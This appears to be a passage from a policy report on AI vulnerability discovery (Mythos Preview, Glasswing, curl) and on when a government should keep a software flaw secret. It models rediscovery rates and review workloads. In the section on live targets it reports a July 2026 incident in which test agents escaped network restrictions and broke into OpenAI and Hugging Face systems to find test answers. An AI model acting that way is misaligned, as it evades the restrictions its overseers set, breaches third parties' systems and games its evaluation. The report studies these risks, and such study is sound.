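Models were finding zero-days before Mythos Preview. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that Mythos Preview's abilities continued a trend. He leads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 2024, a system using a language model found and repaired a flaw in the SQLite database. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found 15 zero-days with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's Big Sleep system found about 20. These examples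 show that policymakers had some warning, but not that anyone could have predicted thousands of findings in 2026. The forecast Meserole cites is for scores on a programming test, not for numbers of flaws.

### How many findings people have confirmed and fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table's first three rows use figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, and the last row uses VulnCheck's count from November.

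| Findings | Who checked them | What held up | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glasswing partners: more than 10,000 of high or critical severity | The partners | No overall figure | No overall figure |
| Firefox 150: 271 | Mozilla | 271 | 271 |
| Open-source projects, May: 6,202 that the model rated high or critical | Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 | 1,587 were real, and 1,094 were high or critical | 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers |
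| Open-source projects, November: 37,966 of all severities | Reviewers had checked only some of them | Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of checked findings are real | 217 in Anthropic's public ledger |

Mozilla's count is the most reliable, because the people responsible for the code confirmed the flaws and fixed all of them. The partners' total is much weaker evidence, because each partner checked its own results and Anthropic has published only a few examples rather than a full breakdown. In one example, the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them high or critical severity.

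About nine in ten of the open-source findings that reviewers checked in May were real, and about six in ten deserved their high or critical rating. Anthropic calculated from these rates that its 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, but Anthropic sends the most severe reports to human reviewers first, so a smaller share of the rest may be real or serious. The backlog has also grown. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them.

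Maintainers have agreed less with the model's severity ratings than Anthropic's contractors did. In April, the contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both the model and a maintainer, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. Maintainers may want to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best which parts of a program an attacker can reach.

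Few of the reported flaws have been patched, by any count. Coopersmith (2026) relayed figures from Anthropic's dashboard to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. On 22 May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. Anthropic pointed out that most of its reports were still within the 90-day deadline. That was a reasonable explanation in May, but it can't explain why the ledger listed only 15 more fixes in November than in early September.

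Anthropic's own records are also inconsistent. In September, its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and its ledger showed 202. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a seller of vulnerability information, separately counts flaws credited to Anthropic that have an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue. His count had reached 442 by November. The true number of patches is probably well above 217. VulnCheck also compares 217 with all 37,966 findings, which makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic hasn't told them about most of the findings. Much of the gap between findings and patches is due to reviewers' and maintainers' limited time, and an unpatched finding can still be a real flaw.

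Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. He also says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, though he offers no test to support this. But the Firefox test compares Mythos Preview only with another Anthropic model, and the Glasswing totals include no comparison, so neither shows that it finds flaws better than other companies' models do.

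### What the maintainers of curl found

The most detailed outside check comes from curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos Preview report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, his team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

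He still considers AI tools far better than older kinds of code analysis. Tools other than Mythos Preview, including one from OpenAI, had already led to 200 to 300 repairs in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those fixed vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was searching one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, after several competitors had already found the easier flaws. One scan of curl is a poor guide to how the model would do on an image library that no AI has examined.

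In November, Anthropic sent curl's maintainers 45 more vulnerability reports from a later scan, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 reports (91 percent) identified a real problem, but only five (11 percent) identified a vulnerability.

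This may explain how Anthropic can report that over 90 percent of its findings are real while a maintainer finds most of them unimportant. The result depends on where a project draws the line between a bug and a vulnerability, and curl had recently raised its threshold. For an agency building a stockpile, the lower figure is the relevant one, and even that overstates the number of useful flaws, because low-severity flaws are rarely worth keeping secret.

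### Exploiting flaws with no published solution

A model can do well on old flaws by remembering what people have written about them. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that advantage by using flaws for which nobody had published a description or a fix. The researchers had reported some of these flaws privately, and the software's makers had not yet patched them. The study tested seven combinations of a model and a harness in five software environments. In some tasks, each combination had to exploit a flaw, and in others it had to repair one without breaking the software. Fixed test programs scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

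Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for exploits, 0.60. The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 0.59 and 0.52, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.04. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, averaged 0.12 in a separate experiment. Each score measures a model together with its harness, so the scores don't rank the models alone. They also don't give the proportion of flaws that a system fully exploited.

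Systems scored higher on repairs than on exploits in two of the five environments, and higher on exploits in the other three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well enough to check, and five environments are too few to represent software in general. Still, the study is good evidence that models can sometimes exploit flaws without a published solution to copy. It does not measure how well models find flaws, because the researchers had already found the flaws themselves.

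The same team also tested the systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 201 of them. For these flaws, the systems received crash information and only had to reproduce the fault, which is much easier than writing a full exploit. The much lower scores on the unpublished flaws therefore don't show that the systems were recalling the public ones from training.

### Success against live targets

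Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both multistep attack simulations built by Britain's AI Security Institute. These simulations test whether a model can get from one machine to the next, but they are not live systems with defenders trying to keep the model out.

An accident in July 2026 is more direct evidence that AI agents can exploit new flaws in systems in real use. Heldt and colleagues recount that OpenAI was testing agents with reduced safeguards when the agents exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to get around restrictions on their network access. The agents then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to the test. One incident doesn't show how often an attempt would succeed, or whether the agents could have got into a network with stronger defences.

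Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, found that only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, were known to have led to attacks (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

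More flaws are being exploited, even though the percentage is low. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. The share stayed small because disclosures also grew, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers think n-days account for most of the growth in exploitation, although zero-day attacks also rose, from an average of eight a month to 11.

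Attackers have exploited at least one flaw that an AI system found. An AI agent from the company Hacktron discovered it in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its public disclosure. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probable AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. The difference may be mostly because researchers direct AI tools at important software.

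Figures for disclosed flaws are also a poor measure of what a secret stockpile could do, because successful disclosure should keep the number of attacks low. If an agency kept the image flaw secret and used it undetected, Google would not count it as a disclosure or an attack.

### Whether a model keeps finding more

Running a model repeatedly on the same code should find fewer new flaws each time, although people sometimes call its supply of flaws renewable because whoever has the model can run it again. If one scan has probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, then *k* independent scans have a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of finding it at least once. The easy flaws turn up quickly, and later scans mostly find them again.

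Suppose the image library contains 20 flaws that a model can find. Each scan has a 50 percent chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and a 2 percent chance of finding each of ten hard ones. The first scan finds about five flaws. By the tenth, the rate has fallen to about one new flaw every six scans. If a scan costs $1,000, the average cost of finding a new flaw rises from about $190 on the first scan to about $5,700 on the tenth. The rate could fall faster in practice, since scans by the same model are not fully independent and may keep missing the same flaws.

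There is very little data to check this. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs one model repeatedly on unchanged code and counts the new flaws after each run. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD come close, but Carlini and colleagues report only the total number of findings. If most of the several dozen findings came in the first hundred runs, the model had nearly exhausted what it could find, whereas a steady rate would mean it had many more left to find.

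The history of curl is the nearest substitute. Stenberg wrote in May that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find, as the calculation predicts. Yet by November his team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Curl had published 188 in its whole history as of May, including some from early 2026. The supply in this very heavily searched program has clearly not run out, though both of Anthropic's scans found only flaws of low severity. These figures don't isolate the effect of repeated searching, because the code kept changing, people used many different tools, and Anthropic doesn't say which model it used in November.

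A stronger model can find flaws that an earlier one missed. In the image library, a new model with a 50 percent chance of finding each hard flaw would find about four of the eight that remained after ten scans. In a real case, Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Two releases are unlikely to have added that many new flaws, so most of the difference probably came from the better model or from more searching. A larger budget also helps, but the calculation suggests that spending ten times as much on the same model yields far fewer than ten times as many flaws.

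New code adds flaws too, and curl's developers merged more than 300 changes in a little over three weeks in the autumn of 2026. Changes can also make an old mistake dangerous. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Repairs can be incomplete as well. In experiments by Heldt and colleagues, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 tests after a defender had stopped the first one.

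Anthropic's total of open-source findings rose from 23,019 in May to 26,153 in early September and 37,966 in November. In October, Anthropic also began scanning projects that signed up for a new service, so the rise doesn't show that the supply is inexhaustible. The number of findings marked as duplicates in its ledger went from two to 1,670 between September and November. Garrity attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If he is right, separate searchers are finding a noticeable number of the same flaws.

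Defenders could eventually reduce the supply. Carlini and colleagues expect developers to use models to remove flaws from new code before releasing it, which would leave mainly flaws in older code to find. Safer programming languages would help less than people often hope. Stenberg estimates that using one would have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

On this evidence, the supply across all software can fairly be called "renewable" while models keep improving and developers keep writing flawed code, but the term doesn't suit what one fixed model can find in one program. An agency that wants to read the official's messages needs exploitable flaws in the software on that phone, and a model might find all the flaws it can there within weeks. The agency would then have to wait for a new version of the software or get a better model.

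## When keeping a flaw secret pays, and how a large supply changes the answer

An agency that keeps the image flaw secret is betting that nobody will use it against the agency's own citizens while the official's messages are still worth reading. The VEP charter requires officials to consider how likely others are to find a flaw, but gives no method for estimating this. Two groups of researchers published estimates in 2017, before language models could search for flaws, and their best-known figures differ by a factor of about two. Neither group could see the flaws that hostile governments and criminals find and keep secret, which matter most to the agency's bet.

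### What researchers measured in 2017

Outsiders almost never get to examine a working collection of secret exploits, but Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined one for RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The records they studied cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from a single firm they give the pseudonym BUSBY, and leave out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. The collection is probably a fair stand-in for a government stockpile, because some of the firm's researchers had worked for governments and governments used many of its products.

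By March 2016, 83 of the 207 had become public, including eight that BUSBY itself disclosed. Another 21 no longer worked on current versions because developers had rewritten the code without noticing the flaw.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit stays secret for 6.9 years on average, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits were exposed within about 18 months, while a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The estimate is based on 127 exploits that were either still secret or exposed by others, and it assumes that the risk of exposure stays the same from year to year. Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the exposed ones would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research that counts a patient who is still alive as having lived at least that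 long. Neither the type of flaw nor the operating system reliably predicted how long an exploit would stay secret, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

The most quoted figure is the share of a stockpile that outsiders expose in a year. Ablon and Bogart put it at 5.76 percent, the median across one-year windows of their 14 years of data, with dead exploits removed after each window. For 90-day windows, the median was 0.87 percent.

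These figures are hard to reconcile with an average life of 6.9 years. If the risk is constant, that average implies that outsiders expose about 13.5 percent of the exploits each year. Much of the gap probably comes from how the figures were calculated. The yearly figure includes exploits whose status was uncertain and exploits that had vanished in a rewrite, both of which the survival analysis left out, and a median gives little weight to years with heavy losses. An official could defend either number as the chance of losing a typical exploit within a year.

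BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and these stayed secret less reliably than the rest. Seven became public, after about 17 months on average. Nine is too few to prove much, but the result adds to the worry about the VEP's exemption for flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement.

Logan Brown, who ran the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, thought an average of 6.9 years was much too long. He put the average nearer to one year and the maximum at three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. He was speaking from experience and gave no data.

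Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often separate people report the same flaw to the software's maker. They collected more than 2,600 reported flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties reported it before the public learned of it. Overall, 12.7 percent of the flaws were rediscovered, with rates of 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. The rate for OpenSSL was only 3.4 percent, but that is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws.

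Those figures are corrected. In the month the paper came out, Herr and Schneier (2017) announced in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had found two mistakes in it. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome, and some people had reported the same flaw twice. Removing these cases lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. The corrected version also drops a thought experiment about the flaws that intelligence agencies hold.

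One likely reason the studies differ is that people who report flaws for rewards concentrate on the same popular programs, and BUSBY's researchers had no reason to do the same. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques, and that patiently reading code reveals mistakes that automated testing misses.

The two studies also counted over different periods. Herr and colleagues describe their results as annual rates, but they could count a second report only if it came before the flaw became public, which might be a few weeks after the first report. More than 60 percent of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month. If the makers had left those flaws unpatched for a year, more people would presumably have found them.

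If a foreign spy agency had found one of these flaws and kept it secret, neither study would have counted the discovery. Ablon and Bogart used public discoveries to estimate what an adversary would find, which they call a "weak assumption". An adversary's specialists might search the same difficult targets in the same way as BUSBY, which would make overlap more common. Or they might stop after finding two or three ways into a target, which would make overlap rarer. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a similar doubt, noting that critics worry about something slightly different from how often flaws become public.

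The NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked provide the nearest thing to direct evidence. Herr and colleagues note that the leak included five serious flaws, and that somebody else had already found and used one of them before the maker patched it, which would be a rediscovery rate of 20 percent. They advise scepticism because nobody outside the NSA knows how large its full collection was. But this is the only one of these figures that involves flaws held by a government and a hostile finder.

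### Sparse flaws, dense flaws and "nobody but us"

Whether two searchers find the same flaw depends partly on how many there are to find. In 2014, Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, a post to a security mailing list, explains that repairing one flaw removes a good part of the danger if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand, in which case the money spent finding it was wasted.

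Geer believed flaws were scarce enough for the United States to buy up the whole market. The government would offer ten times any competing bid and then publish everything it bought, which would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. He acknowledged that if flaws were plentiful, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and software makers. He also thought flaws in machine-written programs might change his analysis, though he couldn't say in which direction.

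People had been trying to answer the question for at least a decade by then. Freedom to Tinker's *An Inexhaustible Supply of Bugs* (2004) describes how the researcher Eric Rescorla fitted a standard model of software reliability to records of reported flaws to estimate how many remained. He doubted that finding and patching flaws did much good in the long run. Early automated systems also provided evidence that flaws are dense. Healey recalls that Mayhem, which won a US government hacking contest, found nearly 14,000 vulnerabilities in Debian, a popular version of Linux, although only 250 of them were new.

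RAND's low yearly rediscovery rate doesn't establish whether flaws are plentiful. As Ablon and Bogart point out, two searchers will rarely find the same flaw if there are a great many flaws, or if there are few but all are very hard to find.

When searching was slow, a large number of flaws made it unlikely that an adversary would find the same one an agency had kept secret. It no longer does once adversaries can search on the same scale. Suppose a program has 6,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and an agency keeps one. If an adversary finds three, the chance that the agency's flaw is among them is one in 2,000. If the adversary has a model that finds 3,000, the chance is one in two, the same as if the program had six flaws and the adversary had found three.

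American intelligence officials use the phrase "nobody but us" for a flaw that only the United States can exploit. Others may not know about it, or they may lack the equipment or computing power to use it. Ablon and Bogart set out a strict version of this test, under which a government should keep a flaw only if it is confident that nobody else will find it. Few flaws could pass. RAND found no characteristic that distinguished long-lived flaws from others, so an official in 2017 would have had little basis for such confidence about any particular flaw.

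### A rule for a single flaw

A less demanding test is to accept some risk of rediscovery and ask whether the access is worth it. The rule below is an illustration with invented values, and no government has said that it decides this way. It uses four quantities:

- *v* is what access through the flaw is worth to the government each year.
- *r* is the yearly rate at which an adversary finds the flaw.
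- *h* is the harm the adversary then does.
- *d* is the yearly rate at which somebody else gets the flaw patched.

A rate of 10 percent a year means that the chance of the event over any short period is 10 percent times the period's length in years. The rule assumes that the agency loses access as soon as either event happens.

The two events together occur at a rate of *r* + *d*, so access lasts 1/(*r* + *d*) years on average and is worth *v*/(*r* + *d*) in total. The probability that the adversary arrives before the patch is *r*/(*r* + *d*), which makes the expected harm *hr*/(*r* + *d*). Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives:

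(*v* − *rh*)/(*r* + *d*)

This is positive only if *v* is greater than *rh*. That is, a flaw is worth keeping secret when a year of access is worth more than the harm expected in a year.

For the image flaw, suppose the official's messages are worth $1 million a year and an adversary would do $10 million of damage. Then *h* is 10*v*, and the threshold for *r* is 10 percent a year. RAND's average life implies that *d* is roughly 14 percent. If *r* is 5 percent, the agency can expect about five years of access worth $5.3 million against $2.6 million of harm, so it should keep the flaw secret. If *r* is 20 percent, it can expect $2.9 million of access and $5.9 million of harm, so it should tell the volunteers.

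The patching rate *d* affects how much is at stake, but not whether to keep the flaw, because a patch ends the access and the danger together. This makes it hard to settle the argument with the 2017 studies, since both mostly measured how soon someone who publishes or reports flaws will find one, which is much closer to *d* than to *r*. Using their figures for *r* means assuming that adversaries find flaws at the same pace as those people. Even then, the results fall on both sides of a 10 percent threshold. RAND's 5.76 percent is below it, which supports keeping the flaw, but the 13.5 percent implied by the average life RAND reports is above it, which supports disclosure. The OpenSSL rate is below the threshold, Chrome's is barely above it, and Android's is more than double it.

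The rule leaves out the chance that someone steals or leaks the exploit, which an agency would have to add to *r*. It also treats disclosure as harmless, although attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch and organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch, according to a figure Healey cites. Secrecy mostly postpones this danger, because a flaw that becomes public three years from now will need a patch then, and users who are slow to install it will be exposed. Secrecy avoids the danger only if people stop using the software before the flaw becomes public.

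The hardest quantity to estimate is probably *h*, which should include only harm that disclosure would have prevented. A foreign spy agency that already has ten other ways into the messaging app gains little from an eleventh, so *h* is smaller when the app has many flaws. *v* is smaller too, because the American agency also has other ways in.

### Whether different models find the same flaws

Frontier models affect *r* most directly, because an adversary with a similar model may read the same code and notice the same mistake. Two governments running copies of one model would have nearly everything in common except their instructions and budgets. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered even if both finders had used the same testing tool, reasoning that attackers are likely to have a widely available tool too. Ablon and Bogart similarly warn that researchers who share techniques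 could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones.

Suppose two agencies use the same model to scan the library with ten easy flaws (each with a 50 percent chance of turning up in a scan) and ten hard ones (2 percent each), and their scans are independent. After one scan each, either agency can expect its rival to have found about 48 percent of the flaws it holds. After ten scans each, that share rises to about 87 percent, because both have found practically all the easy flaws. The rival is less likely to have found any given hard flaw, but the chance is still 18 percent. If those ten scans take the rival a year, that chance is too high to justify keeping the image flaw secret.

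An agency with its own model can estimate how likely a rival is to find the same flaw by rerunning the search many times from scratch and counting how often the model finds it. If the model finds it in half the runs, a rival with a similar model probably has it already. If it finds it in only one run in 500, the flaw may stay secret for a while. Officials could never repeat a human expert's discovery this way. The test would understate the risk if the rival had a better or different model, or ran far more scans.

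There is little evidence on whether different models find the same flaws. Jeffrey Martin, a vice president at the security company Xint, writes for Federal News Network that his team reproduced Mythos Preview's findings in FreeBSD and FFmpeg and discovered 12 more zero-days in the same programs. This is a company's claim about its own system, and a flaw is much easier to find once someone has announced it. The 12 extra zero-days might mean that the two systems find different flaws, but Anthropic was withholding most of its findings at the time, and some of the 12 could have been among them.

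The growing numbers of duplicates that Google and Anthropic report suggest more overlap, but the counts don't separate finds by people, models and older tools. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl found little after other AI tools had been through the code. This also suggests overlap, but the scan may not have been very thorough.

A better test would give two companies' models the same code at the same time, without letting either see the other's results. The overlap in their findings would also help estimate the total number of flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one model finds 50 flaws, the other finds 40, and 10 of those are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 10, or 200. The estimate is too low when some flaws are easier to find than others. In the library example, one scan by each agency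 would give an estimate of about 11 flaws when there are 20. No published test of frontier models seems to have compared models this way.

Adversaries have at least started to search. According to Federal News Network, Google's threat researchers reported with high confidence on 11 May 2026 that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires an extra code or device at login. Google also said that groups linked to China and North Korea were pursuing AI to find vulnerabilities. So *r* is probably higher for many flaws than it was in 2017, although nobody can say by how much.

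### Choosing among several flaws

If the agency has only one flaw, it must choose between keeping the access and getting the flaw repaired. If a model finds several that give the same access, the agency can keep one and report the others. It should keep the one with the lowest *rh*, since they are all equally valuable to the agency.

Suppose the agency has two ways to read the official's messages. One is the image flaw, for which *h* is 10*v*. The other is a flaw in a brand of phone sold almost entirely in the official's country. Few people in the agency's country or allied countries own one, so *h* is 2*v*. The table compares the two flaws, with *v* at $1 million and *d* at 14 percent as before.

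| Yearly rate at which an adversary finds the flaw (*r*) | Average years of access | Chance that the adversary comes before a patch | Net value of keeping the image flaw (*h* = 10*v*) | Net value of keeping the phone flaw (*h* = 2*v*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.3 | 26% | $2.6 million | $4.7 million |
| 10% | 4.2 | 42% | $0 | $3.3 million |
| 30% | 2.3 | 68% | −$4.5 million | $0.9 million |
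| 60% | 1.4 | 81% | −$6.8 million | −$0.3 million |

At 30 percent, the agency should report the image flaw and may keep the phone flaw. At 60 percent, it should report both. It shouldn't keep both at any of the rates in the table, because each row shows what a flaw is worth when it is the agency's only way in, and a second flaw adds only its value as a spare.

A spare exploit is worth little. Suppose an exploit works for five years on average and the agency needs six months to replace it. Without a spare, the agency lacks access about 9 percent of the time, so a spare is worth about 0.09*v* a year. For a flaw as dangerous as the image flaw, *r* would have to be below 0.9 percent to justify keeping it in reserve. If a model can find a replacement in a month, the limit falls below 0.2 percent. An army preparing for war might value a spare far more, since losing access for one week could be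 disastrous. For routine spying, a large reserve of flaws in popular software seems hard to justify.

Ablon and Bogart reached a similar view without considering AI. Because exploits lasted so long, they thought a few spares would be enough for a given program, and that governments could report any similar flaws to the maker. But they warned that when someone discloses a flaw, other researchers rush to search the surrounding code and find nearby flaws, so reporting a spare could expose the flaw the agency is still using. They suggested setting a minimum distance between the flaws an agency reports and the one it keeps. That distance would have to be larger now, because a patch to the image library might lead every company with a scanning model to search the whole library again that week.

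Cheap replacements strengthen the case for disclosure even when the agency holds only one flaw. The *v* in the rule should be what the agency would lose by giving up this flaw, which is less than the value of the messages if it can soon read them another way. Suppose a model can find a replacement in a month for $20,000, about what Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost. Reporting the image flaw then costs the agency about $83,000 in missed messages plus the $20,000, or roughly $100,000. Keeping it carries $2.6 million of expected harm, even at an *r* of 5 percent. The agency therefore does better to report the flaw and find another, although under the simple rule it would have kept the flaw at that rate.

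The replacement is also a secret flaw that exposes the same users, but it was in the software before the agency found it. Reporting the image flaw and using the replacement therefore leaves users exposed to one flaw instead of two. The same reasoning applies to the replacement and to each flaw after it, so the agency should keep reporting and replacing flaws until the next one is expensive to find. How long that takes depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense. In one program searched by one model, it could take only weeks.

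### The case for keeping more

Secrecy starts to look better when replacement flaws become hard to get. Healey describes the coming wave of AI discoveries as a "cleansing forest fire", a phrase he takes from Rob Joyce, after which a new generation of software could emerge with all its vulnerabilities found and patched. He considers this a hopeful outcome, but one that would come only after years of damage. An intelligence agency would then have few ways into any system. If the value of access through one surviving flaw doubled while the harm stayed the same, the threshold for the image flaw would rise from 10 to 20 percent. Many searches would also have missed the surviving flaws, so *r* might be low.

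This argument is right about *v* and *r*, but *h* might not stay the same. Foreign spies and criminals would also have lost most of their ways into systems, so they would make more use of any flaw they found. If *v* and *h* both double, the threshold stays the same. A surviving flaw would then be worth keeping only because it was hard to find, and a better model could suddenly make it easy to find. The argument also doesn't justify withholding flaws now, while they are still plentiful. The easy flaws an agency keeps in the hope that they will become valuable are the ones others are most likely to find.

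Another argument for secrecy applies now to a country whose model is better than anyone else's. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in April 2026 that a state using Mythos Preview is "almost by definition going to find vulnerabilities no one else knows of". Sulmeyer described success in offensive operations as a race between attackers who know about a flaw and defenders who have to find it, fix it and distribute the fix. If only one side has the model and the defenders don't know about the flaw, he said, "it's pretty open season". He also thought the model would let officials offer political leaders new options on a much larger scale.

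Under the rule, a sole holder has a low *r*. But Buchanan's "almost by definition" goes too far. The OpenBSD flaw went unreported for 27 years, which shows only that nobody had told the maintainers. A foreign agency could have been using it for ten of those years, and no public record would show it.

The advantage is also temporary. Jordan Schneider, the interview's host, asked how long it might last, comparing it with the four years in which the United States alone had the atomic bomb. Suppose *r* for the image flaw is 2 percent while one country has the model, and doubles every six months as others catch up. *r* then reaches the 10 percent threshold after about 14 months. The agency should keep the flaw until then and report it, which is a version of Daniel's old question about using a flaw briefly before disclosing it. If *r* doubles every three months, the agency has seven months. The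 charter requires a review of retained flaws only once a year, so the next review could come five months after the agency should have disclosed the flaw.

Probably no government had even that long with Mythos Preview. The Project Glasswing partners were soon using the model to repair their own software, and Buchanan said he didn't know what arrangement Anthropic had with the US government. Those repairs raise *d*, so a flaw that the model finds easily may be fixed before an agency gets much use from it. If *d* is 100 percent a year instead of 14, and *r* is 2 percent, the image flaw's net value falls from $5 million to about $800,000. The agency must still subtract the cost of making the exploit, which took BUSBY's people a median of 22 days once they had found a flaw. An open-weight model has since nearly matched Claude Opus 5 in the exploit tests by Heldt and colleagues, so a state planning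 around sole possession of such a model should probably expect its advantage to last only months.

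## Case-by-case review when flaws arrive by the thousand

Each time an agency reports a flaw and finds a replacement, the officials who review flaws have another decision to make. Under the VEP charter, every flaw goes through the same stages, from a written submission to a yearly re-review, so the workload grows roughly in proportion to the number of flaws.

Most of the flaws that companies' models find will never enter the process. Once Anthropic has told a maker about a flaw, it counts as publicly known under the charter, so the board has nothing to decide. The workload depends mainly on the flaws that agencies find themselves and those the government hears about before the maker does. An NSA team that wants to read one official's messages may need only a handful of flaws. But a model that searches a messaging app reports every flaw it finds, including ones the team has no use for, and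 each new flaw that the team confirms meets the charter's test for review.

### Where the stages jam

Flaws may escape review most easily when an agency leaves them unconfirmed. The charter requires submission "as soon as practicable", but if a model produces 10,000 suspected flaws and the agency has staff to check 500, it can reasonably say that it has not yet discovered the other 9,500. Those stay on a government server, unreviewed and unreported. An operator who needs a way into a particular phone can still search them and check only the promising ones.

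The technical assessment has a different weakness, because the charter's questions are about one flaw at a time. Several flaws that would each score low can combine into a critical one, called a chain. Ari Schwartz, one of the former White House officials who called for firmer rules in 2016, said at a June 2026 panel that he had heard that about 15 percent of Mythos Preview's vulnerabilities were chains (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order*, 2026). This is second-hand, but it fits the exploits that Anthropic described for Linux. Twenty minor flaws in one phone's software make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Most of those combinations would be useless, but a board that considers the twenty flaws separately might miss a critical one.

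High volume would strain consultation most. At 5,000 flaws a year, about 20 would arrive every business day. Since each agency has five business days to respond, it would have about 100 open at once. An overloaded department would probably stop objecting, and the submitting agency's recommendation would then tend to stand. The Department of Commerce presumably has fewer people who can assess an exploit than the NSA does, so the civilian side of the argument would weaken first.

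The process may also be too slow for flaws that other people are finding. A disputed flaw can take about nine weeks to reach the software's maker. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free. The vendor told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. One flaw in a shop's website is weak evidence about flaws deep in a phone, but for a flaw as easy to find as this one, a nine-week review would still have been under way when the eleventh report arrived.

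### A workload estimate

The government doesn't publish how long a review takes, so the following estimate uses invented but plausible figures:

- The submitting agency spends 16 hours assessing each flaw and writing the submission.
- Nine other agencies spend an hour each reading it, and two of them spend a further eight hours each arguing for an equity.
- One flaw in five goes to the board, which discusses it for 15 minutes.
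- The government discloses 90 percent of the flaws, close to the NSA's old figure, and spends four hours on each report to a maker.
- It keeps the remaining 10 percent for an average of 6.9 years, the average life that RAND found. Each yearly re-review takes ten hours of staff time and five minutes of the board's.

An agency's stockpile levels off at the number of flaws it keeps each year multiplied by the average number of years it keeps them. An agency that keeps five a year for 6.9 years each ends up with about 35.

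| | 50 flaws a year | 5,000 flaws a year | 40,000 flaws a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
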